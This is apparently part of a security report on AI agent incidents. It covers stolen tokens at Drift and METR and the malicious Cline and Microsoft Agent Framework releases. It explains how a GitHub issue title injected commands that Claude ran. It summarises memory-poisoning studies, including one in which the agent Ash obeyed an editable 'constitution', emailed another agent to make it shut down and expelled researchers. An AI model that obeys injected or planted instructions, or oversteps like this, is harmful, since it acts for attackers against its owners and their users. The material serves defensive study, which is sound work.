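Requests made with a stolen token appear in the logs under the name of its legitimate holder. Google therefore told Drift's customers to look for unusual activity by their "Drift connection user", the account both Drift and the intruder had used. Investigators have to rely on details such as the address the requests came from, the software that sent them, and their timing and volume.

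The high volume of usage did not alert METR at first because its evaluations already use enormous amounts of computing. Tests of unreleased models had also accustomed its staff to odd error messages and warnings about usage limits, and its internal dashboard did not show everyone the requests that the provider had rejected for exceeding those limits. The credits were free, so METR received no bill and had no spending limit. It caught the theft only when it recognised that a large rise in usage did not come from any evaluation.

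The Drift intruder was easier to recognise afterwards because the traffic came from Tor and was labelled as generic scripting software. The intruder also deleted the export jobs, but this did not remove Salesforce's logs. The intruder's speed was a greater problem. Salesforce Ben, a news site for Salesforce users, reports that the intruder copied the text of Cloudflare's support cases in just over three minutes. Someone who read an alert the next morning would be too late to stop the copying, but could still replace the credentials in the stolen data.

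Several victims learned of the theft from someone else. Salesforce and Salesloft told Cloudflare on 23 August, three days after cancelling the tokens, and Workday (2025), which sells personnel and finance software, says it became aware the same day. Salesforce alerted Klue, and information from Vercel helped Context.ai discover that its tokens had been stolen. A service that holds many customers' records is better placed to notice an approved product behaving strangely in all of them than a single customer, who sees the product reading records as it does every day.

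A service can act on one of these clues automatically by rejecting tokens used from unfamiliar IP addresses. After its breach, Composio limited each existing key to the addresses its owner had used in the previous two weeks. Valid keys then stopped working for customers who were on a VPN or whose address had changed. Agents that run on rented cloud machines often have no fixed address, so Composio had to offer keys without the restriction, which still work from anywhere if stolen.

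### What revocation does

Revoking a token means telling the service that accepts it to stop doing so. Every copy then stops working, including the thief's, even if no one has found the thief. Revocation also cuts off the legitimate product, which is why Drift's customers had to log in again to reconnect Salesforce. It matters a great deal where the token is cancelled, and the companies' accounts show what several similar-looking steps fail to remove.

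| Step | What stops working | What may still work |
|---|---|---|
| Deleting a connection in Composio's settings | Composio's use of the token | The token itself, if the outside service has not cancelled it |
| Revoking a token at the service that issued it | Every copy of that token | Other credentials found in data the thief has already copied |
| Replacing the client keys with which Drift identified itself | All the affected OAuth tokens, according to Salesloft | API keys that customers had created and given to Drift |
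| Changing the user's password | Logins with the old password | OAuth tokens, unless the service cancels them as well |
| Replacing METR's stolen API key | The attacker's use of the models | The attacker's own login to the server |

An intermediary cannot always revoke the credentials it holds. Composio cancelled tokens for about 100 applications, but it could not cancel most connections' API keys, and asked its customers' users to replace them. It also found that Google would not revoke some tokens at its request because a company's administrator had approved them. Those tokens remained valid until the administrator removed the application. Composio wrote to more than 50 other providers so that they could cancel credentials belonging to people Composio could not contact.

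Revoking a token also does not undo what the thief did earlier. Salesloft and Salesforce cancelled Drift's Salesforce tokens on 20 August, two days after the last data theft that Google recorded. It was then up to each customer, rather than Salesloft, to replace every password and key in its stolen records before the thief used them. Vercel similarly warned its customers that deleting a project or an account does not cancel the secrets that were stored there.

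A token that expires quickly makes it less important to notice a theft, and METR has since shortened the life of its credentials. A token that lasted an hour would still have given the Drift intruder time to copy Cloudflare's support cases, and the intruder might have used a stolen refresh token to get another. Even a token tied to a cryptographic key might not have protected METR, because the attacker could log in to the server where the agent kept its credentials.

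## Supply-chain compromise in the Cline and Microsoft Agent Framework releases

Software companies use publishing tokens to release updates under their own names. An attacker who steals a token can release their own code as an update, which customers' computers then download, so the attacker doesn't have to break into each one. This happened to two AI agent products in 2026. On 17 February, somebody released an unauthorised version of Cline, an open-source coding agent. On 17 November, somebody released two unauthorised versions of Microsoft's Agent Framework, a toolkit for building agents.

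Developers download both products from public registries, npm for JavaScript software and PyPI for Python. A developer who requests a package by name gets the newest version unless they specify another. Developers rely on the registry to accept releases only from the real publisher.

### From an issue title to Cline's release system

In December 2025, Cline's maintainers began using an AI agent to sort issues, the bug reports and requests filed on the project's GitHub page. The agent, Claude, ran in GitHub Actions, a service that runs automated jobs for software projects. *Post-mortem*, Cline's own account of the incident (Rizwan, 2026), reports that any GitHub user could start the job by opening an issue, and that Claude could run commands on the machine that handled it.

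In *Clinejection*, the security researcher Adnan Khan (adnanthekhan) found that the job copied each issue's title directly into Claude's prompt. A stranger's words therefore reached the model in the same message as Cline's instructions, so even a model that followed role tags perfectly could not have used them to tell the two apart. Khan tested the attack on a copy of the project with Claude Opus 4.5, and Claude ran his test code every time.

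An attacker who controlled the sorting job could not release software directly. The job could read Cline's code but not change it, and the only secret it directly exposed was a key for Anthropic's models. However, the job shared a cache with Cline's nightly release job, which held the publishing tokens. GitHub Actions stores downloaded software components in this cache for later jobs to reuse, and all jobs on a project's main branch share it, whether or not they were written to use it. Code running in the sorting job could replace the cached components with altered ones, which the release job would then run with access to the tokens.

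Khan found that the tokens the nightly job used to publish test versions gave the same access as those for the main product. The two marketplaces for Cline's editor extensions tie a token to the publisher, npm ties it to the package, and Cline used the same publisher and the same npm package for test and final versions.

The table follows the route Khan described, through to what happened on users' machines.

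| Step | Whose authority the attacker used | What the system relied on | Missing check |
|---|---|---|---|
| A stranger opens an issue | Their own GitHub account | Any GitHub login | Whether the author belonged to the project |
| Claude runs a command | The sorting job's | The wording of the title | A limit on what a stranger's text could set in motion |
| Altered components enter the cache | The sorting job's | An entry with the expected name | Which job had written the entry |
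| The nightly job runs them | The release job's, with its publishing tokens | Files from the project's own cache | Whether the files were the genuine components |
| npm accepts the new version | Cline's npm account | A valid token | Whether Cline's build system had made the release |
| Users' computers install it | The user's | The package's name | Whether the user wanted the extra software |

In the first four steps, each job did what its settings allowed, and the attacker gained access by passing material from a job with fewer permissions to one with more. The sorting agent was a confused deputy because it used the project's access on behalf of someone who had none. Rizwan writes that giving a model command-line access in such a job is "functionally equivalent to giving every GitHub user shell access".

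Nobody has shown that the thief took this route. Khan saw unexplained failures in Cline's nightly release job between 31 January and 3 February, in a pattern characteristic of a cache-poisoning tool he had published. He considers the sorting job the most obvious way in, but says that the intruder's first step is unclear. SafeDep's *AI Agent Cline v2.3.0 Compromised* also says that nobody has publicly confirmed how the thief got the token. The Hacker News (2026) reported that the attack followed Khan's sequence exactly, which is plausible but more than the evidence supports. Rizwan explains how an attacker could have obtained the token, but reports only that a third party used it.

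### The token that Cline failed to cancel

Khan reported the flaw privately on 1 January, then tried email and a direct message to Cline's chief executive. He got no substantive reply and published his findings on 9 February. Cline removed the sorting job within 30 minutes and began replacing its publishing tokens.

Cline replaced the tokens for the two extension marketplaces but deleted the wrong npm token, so the exposed one kept working. To confirm the change, its staff checked npm's page of the organisation's tokens, which showed none active and did not list the exposed token. On 10 February someone wrote anonymously to Khan claiming to hold valid Cline credentials, and Khan passed the message on. Cline replied the next day that it had replaced everything.

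Six days later, at 3:26 a.m. Pacific time on 17 February, somebody used the old token to publish Cline 2.3.0. Cline released a clean version at 11:23 and marked 2.3.0 as deprecated at 11:30, about eight hours after its release. Deprecation warns people against using a version but doesn't remove it, and *Supply Chain Attack targeting Cline installs OpenClaw* (Plate, 2026) reports that the files were still available the following day. Cline now tests that a replaced credential has stopped working instead of relying on a management page.

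The usual figure for the damage, about 4,000 downloads, comes from *Cline Supply Chain Attack Detected* (Likhith, 2026), published by the security company StepSecurity. Neither Khan nor Rizwan gives a count. The figure is plausible because Plate puts the package's monthly downloads at 418,545, or roughly 4,600 in eight hours. Automated systems may download a package many times, so the number of affected people could be much smaller.

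Version 2.3.0 contained the same program as the previous version. The only significant change was an added instruction to install OpenClaw, the agent software used in the *Agents of Chaos* study. Likhith calls OpenClaw dangerous to plant, partly because it can stay active in the background. Plate rates the impact as low and compares the incident to a prank, because the release installed OpenClaw but did not start its background service. Plate is right about this release, but the same token would have let the thief publish a credential stealer, and 4,000 downloads of that would have been serious.

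### Two releases in Microsoft's name

The November attack on Microsoft's package did carry a credential stealer. *Microsoft agent-framework Compromised* (Read, 2026) dates the first malicious version, 1.26.1, to 20:35 UTC on 17 November and the second, 1.26.2, to 21:08. Neither was still available at 21:30. At its usual rate of about 41,000 downloads a week, the package would have been downloaded about 240 times in an hour, including some downloads of older, clean versions.

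Installing the package was enough to expose a computer. Python can process start-up files each time it launches, and packages use these for harmless purposes such as telling Python where to find code. The malicious versions added one that ran the stealer whenever any Python program started in the same environment, even if that program never used Microsoft's framework. The framework kept working normally because both versions still relied on Microsoft's genuine core package.

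According to Help Net Security's *Credential stealer slipped into Microsoft's official Python agent framework*, the stealer copied settings whose names suggested passwords or keys, along with the credential files of common developer tools. It also read the settings of up to 300 other running programs, so it could also steal secrets from software unrelated to agents. It then sent everything in a single request to a public service for testing web messages.

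PyPI quarantined the first version, but the attacker could still publish and uploaded a second.

On 25 November, Microsoft said in *Microsoft Agent Framework repository update* (Taylor, 2026) that the uploads were unauthorised, that the malicious code was in the published packages but not in the project's source code, and that its other Agent Framework packages were unaffected. It did not say how the attacker had been able to publish. Microsoft had closed the source repository as a precaution and had no date for reopening it. The repository was still closed, with no reopening date, at the end of the month, according to ETN's Finnish report *Microsoftin Python-paketista tehtiin Troijan hevonen*. According to KBY Technologies' *Microsoft agent-framework PyPI Package Hijacked*, The Register suggested that somebody had got into an administrator's account on Microsoft's GitHub organisation, but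 nobody else has confirmed this.

### Why a build system can itself be a credential

The stealer also tried to have new credentials issued. Many companies have stopped storing cloud passwords on their servers. On Azure, Microsoft's cloud service, a company can instead give a machine a managed identity. When a program on that machine needs access to a database, it requests a token from Azure, which issues one because the request comes from that machine. Build systems, which automatically assemble and test software, can work similarly. The build service gives the job a signed token that identifies it, and the job exchanges that token for access to the cloud.

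This arrangement removes the password, but anyone who can run code on the machine can get a token. Azure can identify the machine requesting a token but cannot distinguish the company's program from a stealer that arrived in an update. Eric Paulsen of the software company Coder told Help Net Security that a build system able to request tokens "is itself a credential".

Replacing every stored password would not be enough to protect a company that found the stealer. A managed identity has no stored password to replace, so the company also has to review the identity's permissions. Any token that Azure had already issued could keep working until it expired. If the stealer's files were still in place, it would collect the new passwords the next time Python started.

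Taylor therefore told affected users to rebuild from a clean image and replace their credentials, and warned them against simply going back to the earlier version. Even removing the package can set off the stealer. KBY Technologies reports that, according to the security company JFrog, Python's standard uninstall command starts Python, which runs the malicious code again.

Paulsen argues that an attacker who can request new tokens does not need stored passwords. In this case, the attacker could request new tokens only while the malicious files remained on the machine. According to IT-Administrator's *Microsoft-Paket auf PyPI stiehlt Zugangsdaten*, the package downloaded no further malware and did not embed itself in the operating system. Rebuilding a machine would therefore have stopped new requests from it, but the attacker could still have used any tokens already received.

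It is not known whether the attacker obtained any new tokens. StepSecurity said that the code tried to request them but that nobody had confirmed a successful request. JFrog found that the request to Azure DevOps, Microsoft's build service, contained a mistake that would have made it fail. A build job's existing access token could still have leaked if it was stored in the job's settings. JFrog also found that the attacker's collection address was returning errors because of too much traffic, so some of the stolen data may never have arrived. An affected company can't tell whether its data reached the attacker, so it has to assume that the theft worked.

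### What the publisher's name proved

Both attacks used the real package names rather than lookalikes, and the registries accepted the releases as coming from the real publishers. This proved that the uploader could publish under those names, but users also wrongly took it to mean that Cline or Microsoft had written the code and decided to release it.

Checking the digital signature would not have exposed the compromise. Plate compared the registry's records for the bad Cline release with those for an ordinary nightly version and found that npm had signed both with the same key. These signatures guard only against changes made after npm receives a package, and the thief had uploaded the bad release to npm directly.

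Cline's nightly version had a provenance attestation, a signed record of the source code and build job that produced the package. The npm registry held this record because Cline had set up trusted publishing, in which npm accepts GitHub's confirmation of the build job's identity instead of a stored token. The compromised version, 2.3.0, had no attestation and came from an ordinary user account. Plate infers that Cline had enabled trusted publishing without disabling token-based publishing, so the stolen token still worked.

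The missing attestation was publicly visible, and according to Likhith it was part of the reason StepSecurity's monitoring flagged the release 14 minutes after it appeared. The standard installation still went ahead without it. Plate notes that developers could inspect attestations for the few packages they choose themselves, but not for the hundreds or thousands that those packages bring in. He wants package managers to be able to refuse a new version that lacks attestations if earlier versions had them.

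A comparison with the source code would have exposed Microsoft's malicious packages, because the added code was not in the repository. The same was true of an earlier attack on Microsoft in May 2026, when someone uploaded three malicious versions of durabletask within 35 minutes. The package is for Microsoft's cloud service and had more than 400,000 downloads a month. StepSecurity found no matching release or build run in Microsoft's repository and concluded that the attacker had used real publishing credentials and bypassed the build system.

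But a package built from compromised source code would pass a check that it matches its source. StepSecurity reports that on 5 June somebody used the same contributor's account to add files to the durabletask repository itself. The files ran code when a developer opened the project in an AI coding tool or editor. GitHub disabled 73 Microsoft repositories within hours.

### The scale of the TeamPCP campaign

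Attackers can use credentials stolen through one package to take over the next. Akamai, a web-security company, traces one such chain to a group called TeamPCP. In March 2026 the group used a GitHub token it had stolen three weeks earlier from Trivy, a security scanner, through a badly configured build job. It then used further stolen credentials to put data-stealing malware into LiteLLM, a library for calling many different language models, and the Python package of the communications company Telnyx. Okta reports that LiteLLM had 96 million downloads in the previous month and that the malicious versions were available for a little over five hours on 24 March. From these figures, Okta roughly estimates that there were hundreds of thousands of malicious downloads. The attackers claimed to have taken more than 300 gigabytes of data but gave no evidence.

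The stealer in one of the two LiteLLM versions ran when Python started, as the one in Microsoft's release did eight months later. Willison's *Malicious litellm_init.pth in litellm 1.82.8* (2026) noted at the time that installing the package was enough to trigger it. OSV's *MAL-2026-5324* (2026) describes a June case in pyphetools, a smaller Python package, where the stealer also ran at start-up. The shared technique does not show that TeamPCP attacked Microsoft, because anyone could have copied it by November.

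### What pinned versions would have stopped

Pinning a package means requesting one exact version instead of the newest. A lockfile does this for every component a project uses. A project pinned to Cline 2.2.3 or Agent Framework 1.26.0 would not have fetched the malicious releases. According to Taylor, the people who may have received Microsoft's malicious versions are those who installed or upgraded without a pin, ran builds without a pin or lockfile, or merged an automated update.

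A project that kept its existing lockfile would have been protected, because the lockfile names the old version whoever publishes the new one. IT-Administrator says the opposite, that lockfiles would not have protected anyone because the releases came from the genuine publisher. That is true only of projects that updated their lockfiles during those 45 minutes, since the update would have recorded the malicious version as the approved one. Pinning a version postpones the decision to trust a new release.

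Developers can reduce this risk by waiting before they update. StepSecurity sells a check that, by default, blocks npm packages less than two days old. Cline's malicious release was available for eight hours and Microsoft's for less than one, so a two-day wait would have kept them all out. In these cases, security companies found the malicious versions by scanning new releases, so the delay did not depend on other people installing them first and being harmed. However, a developer who always waits also receives urgent security fixes late.

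### What short-lived publishing credentials would have stopped

The token stolen from Cline still worked on 17 February, two weeks after the suspicious failures in Cline's release job and eight days after the company thought it had revoked all its credentials. Trusted publishing uses credentials that expire soon after a build, so one copied in early February would not have worked on the 17th. Cline would also have had no long-lived token to miss when revoking credentials. It now publishes to npm only through trusted publishing, which Telnyx also adopted after its own compromise.

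But the thief may have been able to run code inside Cline's release job. If so, they could perhaps have immediately published a malicious version through the approved route, while the short-lived credential was valid. That version might have had a genuine attestation, since Cline's own build job would have produced it.

No one can say whether short-lived credentials would have protected Microsoft's package without knowing how the attacker got in. They would probably have helped if the attacker had copied a long-lived token, but they might have made no difference if the attacker controlled an administrator's account, because an administrator may be able to approve a new way of publishing.

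### What isolated builds would have stopped

The attack on Cline depended on one job leaving files that another would use. According to Rizwan, the sorting job ran in a temporary environment with no permission to change Cline's code. GitHub discarded the environment afterwards but kept the cache. Khan recommended that release jobs holding publishing secrets use no cache, despite the few minutes' delay this would add. This would have blocked his attack route even if Claude had obeyed every malicious title. He also advised Cline to deny the sorting agent command-line access and to publish nightly versions as a separate package, with tokens that could not release the main one. Cline has since removed caching from its release jobs and stopped using AI for sorting.

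Isolation can also protect the customers of a compromised publisher. Paulsen recommends installing packages from an internal collection of approved versions, running each build in an environment that is deleted afterwards, limiting the build's credentials to an hour, and blocking connections to any address not on an approved list. Blocking connections would probably have helped most against the stealer in the Microsoft release, which had to send its data to an outside address. Deleting the environment would have helped less, since the stealer could copy the build's secrets the first time Python started.

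An attack on the data-monitoring package elementary-data got past the protection that a publisher's own build system is meant to give. According to daily.dev's summary of a StepSecurity analysis, the attacker exploited a flaw in one of the project's automated jobs, used that job's GitHub token to forge a signed release, and triggered the project's normal publishing process. A user checking where the package was built could have found the right build system and a signed commit. The attacker never touched the main branch, so a rule that releases may be built only from code already merged there could have stopped the attack.

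## Memory poisoning and instructions that persist across sessions

An agent reads its stored notes in later sessions and acts on them, so its memory needs protection similar to pinning a software package, which keeps approved code from changing. In case study 10 of *Agents of Chaos*, Shapira and colleagues describe how a non-owner steered the agent Ash through a document that was linked from its memory but not stored there.

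### Rules that a non-owner could rewrite

Negev, a researcher who was not Ash's owner, suggested that the two of them write a "constitution", a set of rules for managing the Discord channel. Ash agreed and saved a link to it in its memory file. The text stayed in a GitHub Gist, a shared web page that Negev could still edit. From then on, Negev could change Ash's rules without sending Ash a message.

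Negev added new rules in the form of holidays. "Agents' Security Test Day" required Ash to get other agents to shut down, and another holiday let Ash send professional emails without asking permission. After a reminder to check which day it was, Ash sent the agent Flux a manipulative email meant to make it shut down. Negev also inserted a table of banned members, accusing them of things such as violence. When asked to enforce the bans, Ash removed people from the Discord server, including researchers in the study. Ash also sent the link to the rules to another agent, Jarvis, without being told to. Any agent that adopted the rules would have come under Negev's control too.

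The memory file gave the text authority that Negev lacked. Ash had refused a non-owner's suspicious requests before, but these instructions came from a document that Ash used as its own rules. Shapira and colleagues did not put the same requests to Ash without the constitution, so the case doesn't show how much the memory file contributed. They suggest that the holidays also helped because explicit rules would have aroused more suspicion.

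Ash had reason to recognise the document, having helped to write it. But a link identifies a document's location, not who wrote its current text, and nothing compared that text with the version Ash had accepted. If Ash had saved the text itself, Negev's later edits would not have changed Ash's copy. The earlier fault would have remained, because a non-owner could still have given Ash standing rules.

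### How a sentence loses its author

In most memory poisoning, the attacker's words only have to enter the memory once, so the attacker does not need a document they can keep editing. The memory system then removes the evidence of where the words came from.

In the earlier example, a false email says that Norbury has changed banks. When the task ends, the harness writes a record of the task to memory. In the *MemoryDojo* test set-up (Yang, Bullwinkel and colleagues, 2026), this record contains the user's request, the agent's messages, its tool calls and their results. At this point the record still shows that the claim came from an email.

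Information can lose its source when it is stored in memory. Many memory systems use another model to condense the record into facts, linked notes or a network of relations. "An email from Norbury gives a new account number" may become "Norbury's account number is" followed by the thief's number. The shorter version is more convenient, but it presents a claim made in an email as a fact.

Weeks later, somebody asks the orchestrator to pay Norbury. The memory system typically compares the request with its stored entries and returns the most similar ones. An entry can match because it is about Norbury, even if nobody has checked it. Yang and colleagues' harness then places the retrieved entries in front of the user's request. A model that follows role tags perfectly may therefore give the thief's account number the same authority as Ines's words. The thief doesn't have to imitate her style,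 because the harness has already changed the label. The orchestrator then acts on the entry as it would on any other company record.

*Hidden in Memory* (Pulipaka, Hlebik and colleagues, 2026) tested documents that induce an assistant to record a made-up fact about its user, such as a preference for a brand of drink or a standing wish to have exported files uploaded to an outside address. In a later session, a stranger's instruction appears to the assistant as its user's preference.

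### Records planted by an ordinary user

Early attacks required a great deal of access. In AgentPoison (2024), the attacker wrote malicious records directly into the agent's memory, where they took effect when a later query contained a trigger the attacker had chosen. *Memory Injection Attacks on LLM Agents via Query-Only Interaction* (Dong, Xu and colleagues, 2025) describes MINJA, an attack that needs only an ordinary user's access to an agent whose users share one memory.

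One attack targeted a medical agent that looks up patient data. The agent stores each question with the reasoning it used to answer, then retrieves similar past cases as worked examples. The attacker asks about patient A and adds a claim that A's records are now under patient B. The agent uses this claim in its reasoning and stores the result. The attacker repeats the question, shortening the claim each time and relying on the earlier records to make the agent continue the pattern. Eventually the stored question looks ordinary, but the stored reasoning still sends the agent to B. A clinician who later asks about A may receive B's data.

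Nothing checks whether this user had any authority to say where the hospital keeps its records. The stored reasoning also hides the user's role, because the agent wrote it.

Dong and colleagues tested three agents running on GPT-4 or GPT-4o, with nine pairs of victim and substitute in each of six set-ups. On average, 98.2% of the attack queries produced a malicious record. Later queries about the victim led to the attacker's reasoning 76.8% of the time, with rates ranging from 57.0% on the medical dataset MIMIC-III to 98.9% for a shopping agent on GPT-4o. Performance on unrelated queries fell by less than 2% on three of the four datasets, so other users would have had little reason to notice.

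The shopping agent kept only records of successful tasks, and its design relies on the user's feedback to identify them. An attacker using the agent would therefore help decide whether their own record was kept, much as intruders could approve their own requests in the ServiceNow and Paperclip cases.

Separate memory for each user would stop MINJA as described, since the attacker's records would never reach the clinician. Dong and colleagues object that an attacker could hijack the victim's account, but they did not test this, and the attacker would first have to impersonate the victim successfully. Separation would also prevent hospital staff from benefiting from each other's past queries, and it would not protect against malicious text that a user's own agent reads in emails and web pages.

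Dong and colleagues also tested GPT-4o as a detector of malicious queries. With a prompt describing this trick, it caught 131 of 135 on MIMIC-III but none on the shopping agent. A general prompt caught 53 of 135 on the shopping agent but also flagged 34 of 50 harmless queries on MIMIC-III.

### Emails and documents against 2026 models

Torres, Shrestha and Misra (2026), in *When Agents Remember Too Much*, studied an attacker who can only send the agent's user an email or a calendar invitation. In one example, an email falsely says that a colleague's address has changed. The agent saves the false address, and when the user later asks it to write to that colleague, it sends the message to the attacker.

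The researchers tested 16 such scenarios on five memory designs and four models, including GPT-5.4-mini and DeepSeek-V4-Flash. The malicious content entered memory about 98% of the time. This is less alarming than it sounds, because most of these designs save whatever arrives, and saving incoming mail is part of an assistant's job. The activation rate, which measures how often the planted memory changed the agent's behaviour once retrieved, is more important, and it averaged about 60%.

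Pulipaka and colleagues tested larger models current in May 2026, using 700 pairs of a document and a false memory. A single reusable attack template made GPT-5.5 save 99.8% of the false preferences and beliefs, and 91.5% of the memories meant to change its later actions. Claude Sonnet 4.6 saved 64.2% and 6.5% respectively. The software around the model partly explains these differences. GPT-5.5 saved far fewer false memories when the researchers presented documents and memory tools to it the way Claude's or Gemini's software does.

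Whether a saved memory did harm depended on the subject of the next request. The memory system returned the false entry at least 90% of the time when the request was on a related subject and at most 18% of the time when it was not. In related tasks that involved actions, the models followed the entry in 60% to 89% of cases. Across all three stages, the attack changed the agent's actions in 3% to 66% of related tasks, depending on the model.

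The researchers then tested previously successful attacks on public web interfaces. The attacks planted the memory in 24 of 25 cases on ChatGPT, 24 of 25 on Claude and 22 of 25 on Kimi. These results show that the method carries over to real products, but they don't measure how often an untested attack would succeed there.

Sellers can use this method to promote their products. In February 2026, Microsoft's security researchers described the planting of recommendations in assistants' memories for profit, which they called AI recommendation poisoning. Pulipaka and colleagues cite the report as evidence that such attacks are practical outside the laboratory. In their own tests, memories meant for commercial manipulation were among the easiest to plant, while instructions to leak data were harder. A user may never question a false brand preference because it looks much like the real preferences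 that a memory is meant to store.

### Whether a fuller memory protects the agent

An agent that has worked for years has many genuine records that compete with the planted ones for retrieval. The original MINJA tests started with memories of four records or none and added 30 to 50 harmless queries, none of which concerned the victim. If attacks work only against such small memories, the published success rates exaggerate the danger.

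In *Memory Poisoning Attack and Defense on Memory Based LLM-Agents*, Devarangadi Sunil, Sinha and colleagues (2026) tested this on a medical agent. With an empty memory, the attack succeeded 62% of the time on GPT-4o-mini and 53% on Llama 3.1 8B. When the agent started with six genuine records, two of them about the victim, success fell to about 7% and 0%, respectively. The agent retrieved only the three records whose wording was closest to the new question, and records of genuine questions about the same patient displaced the planted ones.

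The result is striking but covers only one pair of patients and two attack queries at a time. The researchers next used four attack queries and let the agent retrieve ten records instead of three, and success rose to 38% and 27%. The memory held only ten records at that point, so the agent received all of them. *From Untrusted Input to Trusted Memory* (2026) describes a more general form of this tension, in which generous rules for storing and retrieving records help agents with long tasks but also give attackers more openings.

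The number of genuine records that resemble the victim's question matters more than the total number of records, although Devarangadi Sunil and colleagues expect an attack to be very difficult in a real hospital with millions of records. Dong and colleagues' results are consistent with this explanation. When they raised the number of harmless queries from 25 to 100, the attack's success rate on MIMIC-III fell from 68.9% to 31.1%, because questions there are short and similar for every patient. It stayed above 80% on the other medical dataset and for the shopping agent. A false note about a supplier the furniture maker has never dealt with would compete with hardly any genuine records.

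Yang and colleagues ran the best test of the objection on a recent model, GPT-5.6-Luna. They added one malicious passage to one tool result, then gave the agent a series of ordinary tasks and counted how often it did what the attacker wanted. They tested five memory systems, each with a plain attack and with one that another model had refined for that system. In a further test, they first filled the memory with about 50 earlier conversations, or roughly 500 messages.

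| Memory system | Later tasks affected, plain attack | Later tasks affected, refined attack | Later tasks affected, memory already filled | Runs with at least one affected task, memory already filled |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A-MEM | 21.0% | 44.0% | 4.7% | 31.5% |
| Graphiti | 7.8% | 9.3% | 1.5% | 12.9% |
| Letta | 15.3% | 46.3% | 0% | 0% |
| Mem0 | 7.9% | 21.0% | 2.6% | 21.8% |
| Memora | 20.4% | 29.8% | 5.3% | 45.2% |

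The test with a filled memory also mixed four kinds of work, including banking and travel, so the earlier conversations don't explain the whole drop from the other columns. But when Yang and colleagues ran the mixed work without those conversations, every system had a higher rate of affected tasks.

The objection is therefore right about the size of the effect, but the attack still works. On Memora, only about one in twenty later tasks went wrong, but 45% of the runs contained at least one such task. Torres and colleagues' 60% also came from agents that already held a simulated working week of emails, meetings and contacts, though five days is a short history.

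The memory system's design mattered as much as its contents. Graphiti stored the malicious passage nearly every time but retrieved it in only about a third of later tasks. In one banking run that Yang and colleagues inspected, Graphiti had stored the exact passage but returned only short facts that omitted it. This protection was accidental, and a different attack might get the attacker's message stored as a short fact.

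### Copies that outlast an expiry date

Dong and colleagues argue that deleting old memory entries would not stop MINJA, because an attacker can plant a record just before the victim's query, but they did not measure this. In runs of up to 60 tasks, Yang and colleagues found that the effect of a planted passage faded with time on four of the five memory systems. On Letta it stayed at about 15% of tasks, probably because Letta keeps a block of core memory in the context of every session.

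A planted entry can also produce new ones. If the agent follows it during a later task, the harness writes that task to memory, and the new entry records the harmful action as something the agent did. With the refined attacks, 37% to 63% of the sessions that retrieved malicious content retrieved at least one of these new entries, depending on the memory system. Deleting the original entry on its expiry date would leave the new ones, which have later dates.

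The copies also make the source harder to trace, because the first entry may mention an email, whereas a copy describes the agent's own work. Yang and colleagues suggest that several entries with the same instruction can make it look like an established requirement. An expiry date would work better if every entry kept the date of the entry it came from, but the memory system would then need to record which entries influenced each task.

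### Labelling the source and reviewing what is stored

Developers can mark outside text before the model decides what to save. Pulipaka and colleagues put such text between markers that identified it as untrusted and told the model not to form memories from it. They also tested a defense without markers, in which an automated process had improved the instructions against false memories over many rounds. The table shows how often each model still saved a false preference or belief. In the adapted attacks, the attacker's software had access to the defended prompt.

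| Model | No defence | Source markers | Source markers, adapted attack | Improved instructions | Improved instructions, adapted attack |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 | 99.4% | 69.6% | 84.0% | 0% | 2.6% |
| GPT-5.5 | 99.8% | 4.6% | 4.8% | 1.2% | 15.2% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 64.2% | 0% | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 88.6% | 0% | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| Kimi K2.6 | 95.0% | 4.8% | 3.2% | 6.2% | 64.6% |
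| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 96.2% | 78.8% | 67.4% | 0.4% | 25.2% |

Source markers almost eliminated the problem on four models and did little on the other two, which suggests that a marker protects only if the model has learned to respect it. The improved instructions worked on every model until the attacker adapted to them.

Pulipaka and colleagues confirmed that models with the improved instructions still saved what users directly asked them to save. That may be enough for a personal chat assistant. The furniture maker's orchestrator, however, has to learn from outsiders that a supplier has moved or raised its prices, so it cannot refuse every memory that comes from an email. It needs to save the claim with the sender's name.

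Torres and colleagues propose a defence that does consider the sender, called AM-Sentry. In its middle setting, a model scores each candidate memory between 0 and 1 on its origin, its reliability, its future usefulness and its type. Two formulas then decide whether to save it:

- Usefulness = 0.6 × future usefulness + 0.4 × reliability, which must exceed 0.4.
- Vulnerability = type × (1 − origin), which must stay below 0.6.

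An instruction has a type score of 1.0, contact information 0.1 and a plain fact 0. An email from an untrusted sender has an origin score of 0.2. An instruction in such an email has a vulnerability of 1.0 × 0.8 = 0.8, and AM-Sentry rejects it. But if the email gives a false account number for Norbury and the model classes it as contact information, the vulnerability is only 0.1 × 0.8 = 0.08. If the model also rates the number as essential for future work, usefulness is at least 0.6, even with a reliability of zero, so AM-Sentry would save the thief's account number.

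The strictest setting would probably catch the false change of bank, because it rejects any memory that could redirect communications or enable unauthorised actions. A screen at retrieval also drops untrusted claims that nobody can verify and entries that contradict trusted information. Torres and colleagues report that AM-Sentry greatly reduces the attack's success while keeping the agents useful. But a genuine change of bank looks the same as a false one, so a filter strict enough to stop the thief may also discard a real change from Norbury. The company would do better to keep the entry, mark it as an unconfirmed claim from an email, and have the payment tool refuse to use it until Ines has phoned Norbury on a number she already had.

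The harness would have to assign the label, because it knows that the text arrived by email, and the agent should not be able to edit the label. If a model assigns the label by reading the text, a well-written email can influence its own rating. Devarangadi Sunil and colleagues' trust-scoring defence had this problem. Before saving anything, it combined a model's assessment with automatic checks for dangerous code and known attack phrases. In the test with GPT-4o-mini, it rejected all 23 candidate entries, which blocked every attack but left the agent with no memory. With Gemini 2.0 Flash, it accepted 82 of 151 entries and gave them all perfect scores, although 54 of the 82 were malicious.

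The same defence was supposed to filter entries again at retrieval by their trust scores, which fell slightly as the entries aged. Every malicious entry had the maximum score, so a simulated filter removed none of them. Devarangadi Sunil and colleagues suggest checking a claimed change against a database that users cannot alter. In the medical example, the hospital's own records would have shown that nobody had moved patient A's data.

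## Rogue agents and impersonation between agents

An agent tends to treat messages from other agents in its pipeline, like its own stored notes, as material from inside the company. At the furniture maker, the payment agent acts on whatever task the orchestrator gives it. A false task may come from a forged peer, meaning an attacker posing as the orchestrator, or from a compromised peer, meaning the real orchestrator after an attacker has misled it or taken it over. The payment agent receives the same text either way, but checking the sender's identity helps only against the forged peer.

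### How a weak agent influences a strong one

Developers often divide work so that no single agent or program both reads outside material and can act on it. Safin, Zisad and colleagues (2026) built and attacked such a pipeline in *Trust propagation and structural containment in Multi-agent LLM pipelines*. A Supervisor passes each task along in a fixed order. A Researcher retrieves and summarises documents, a Validator approves or blocks the proposed action, and an Executor carries out approved actions on a database of 1,000 email records from the energy company Enron. Only the Researcher and the Validator use a language model, Google's open model gemma4:31b.

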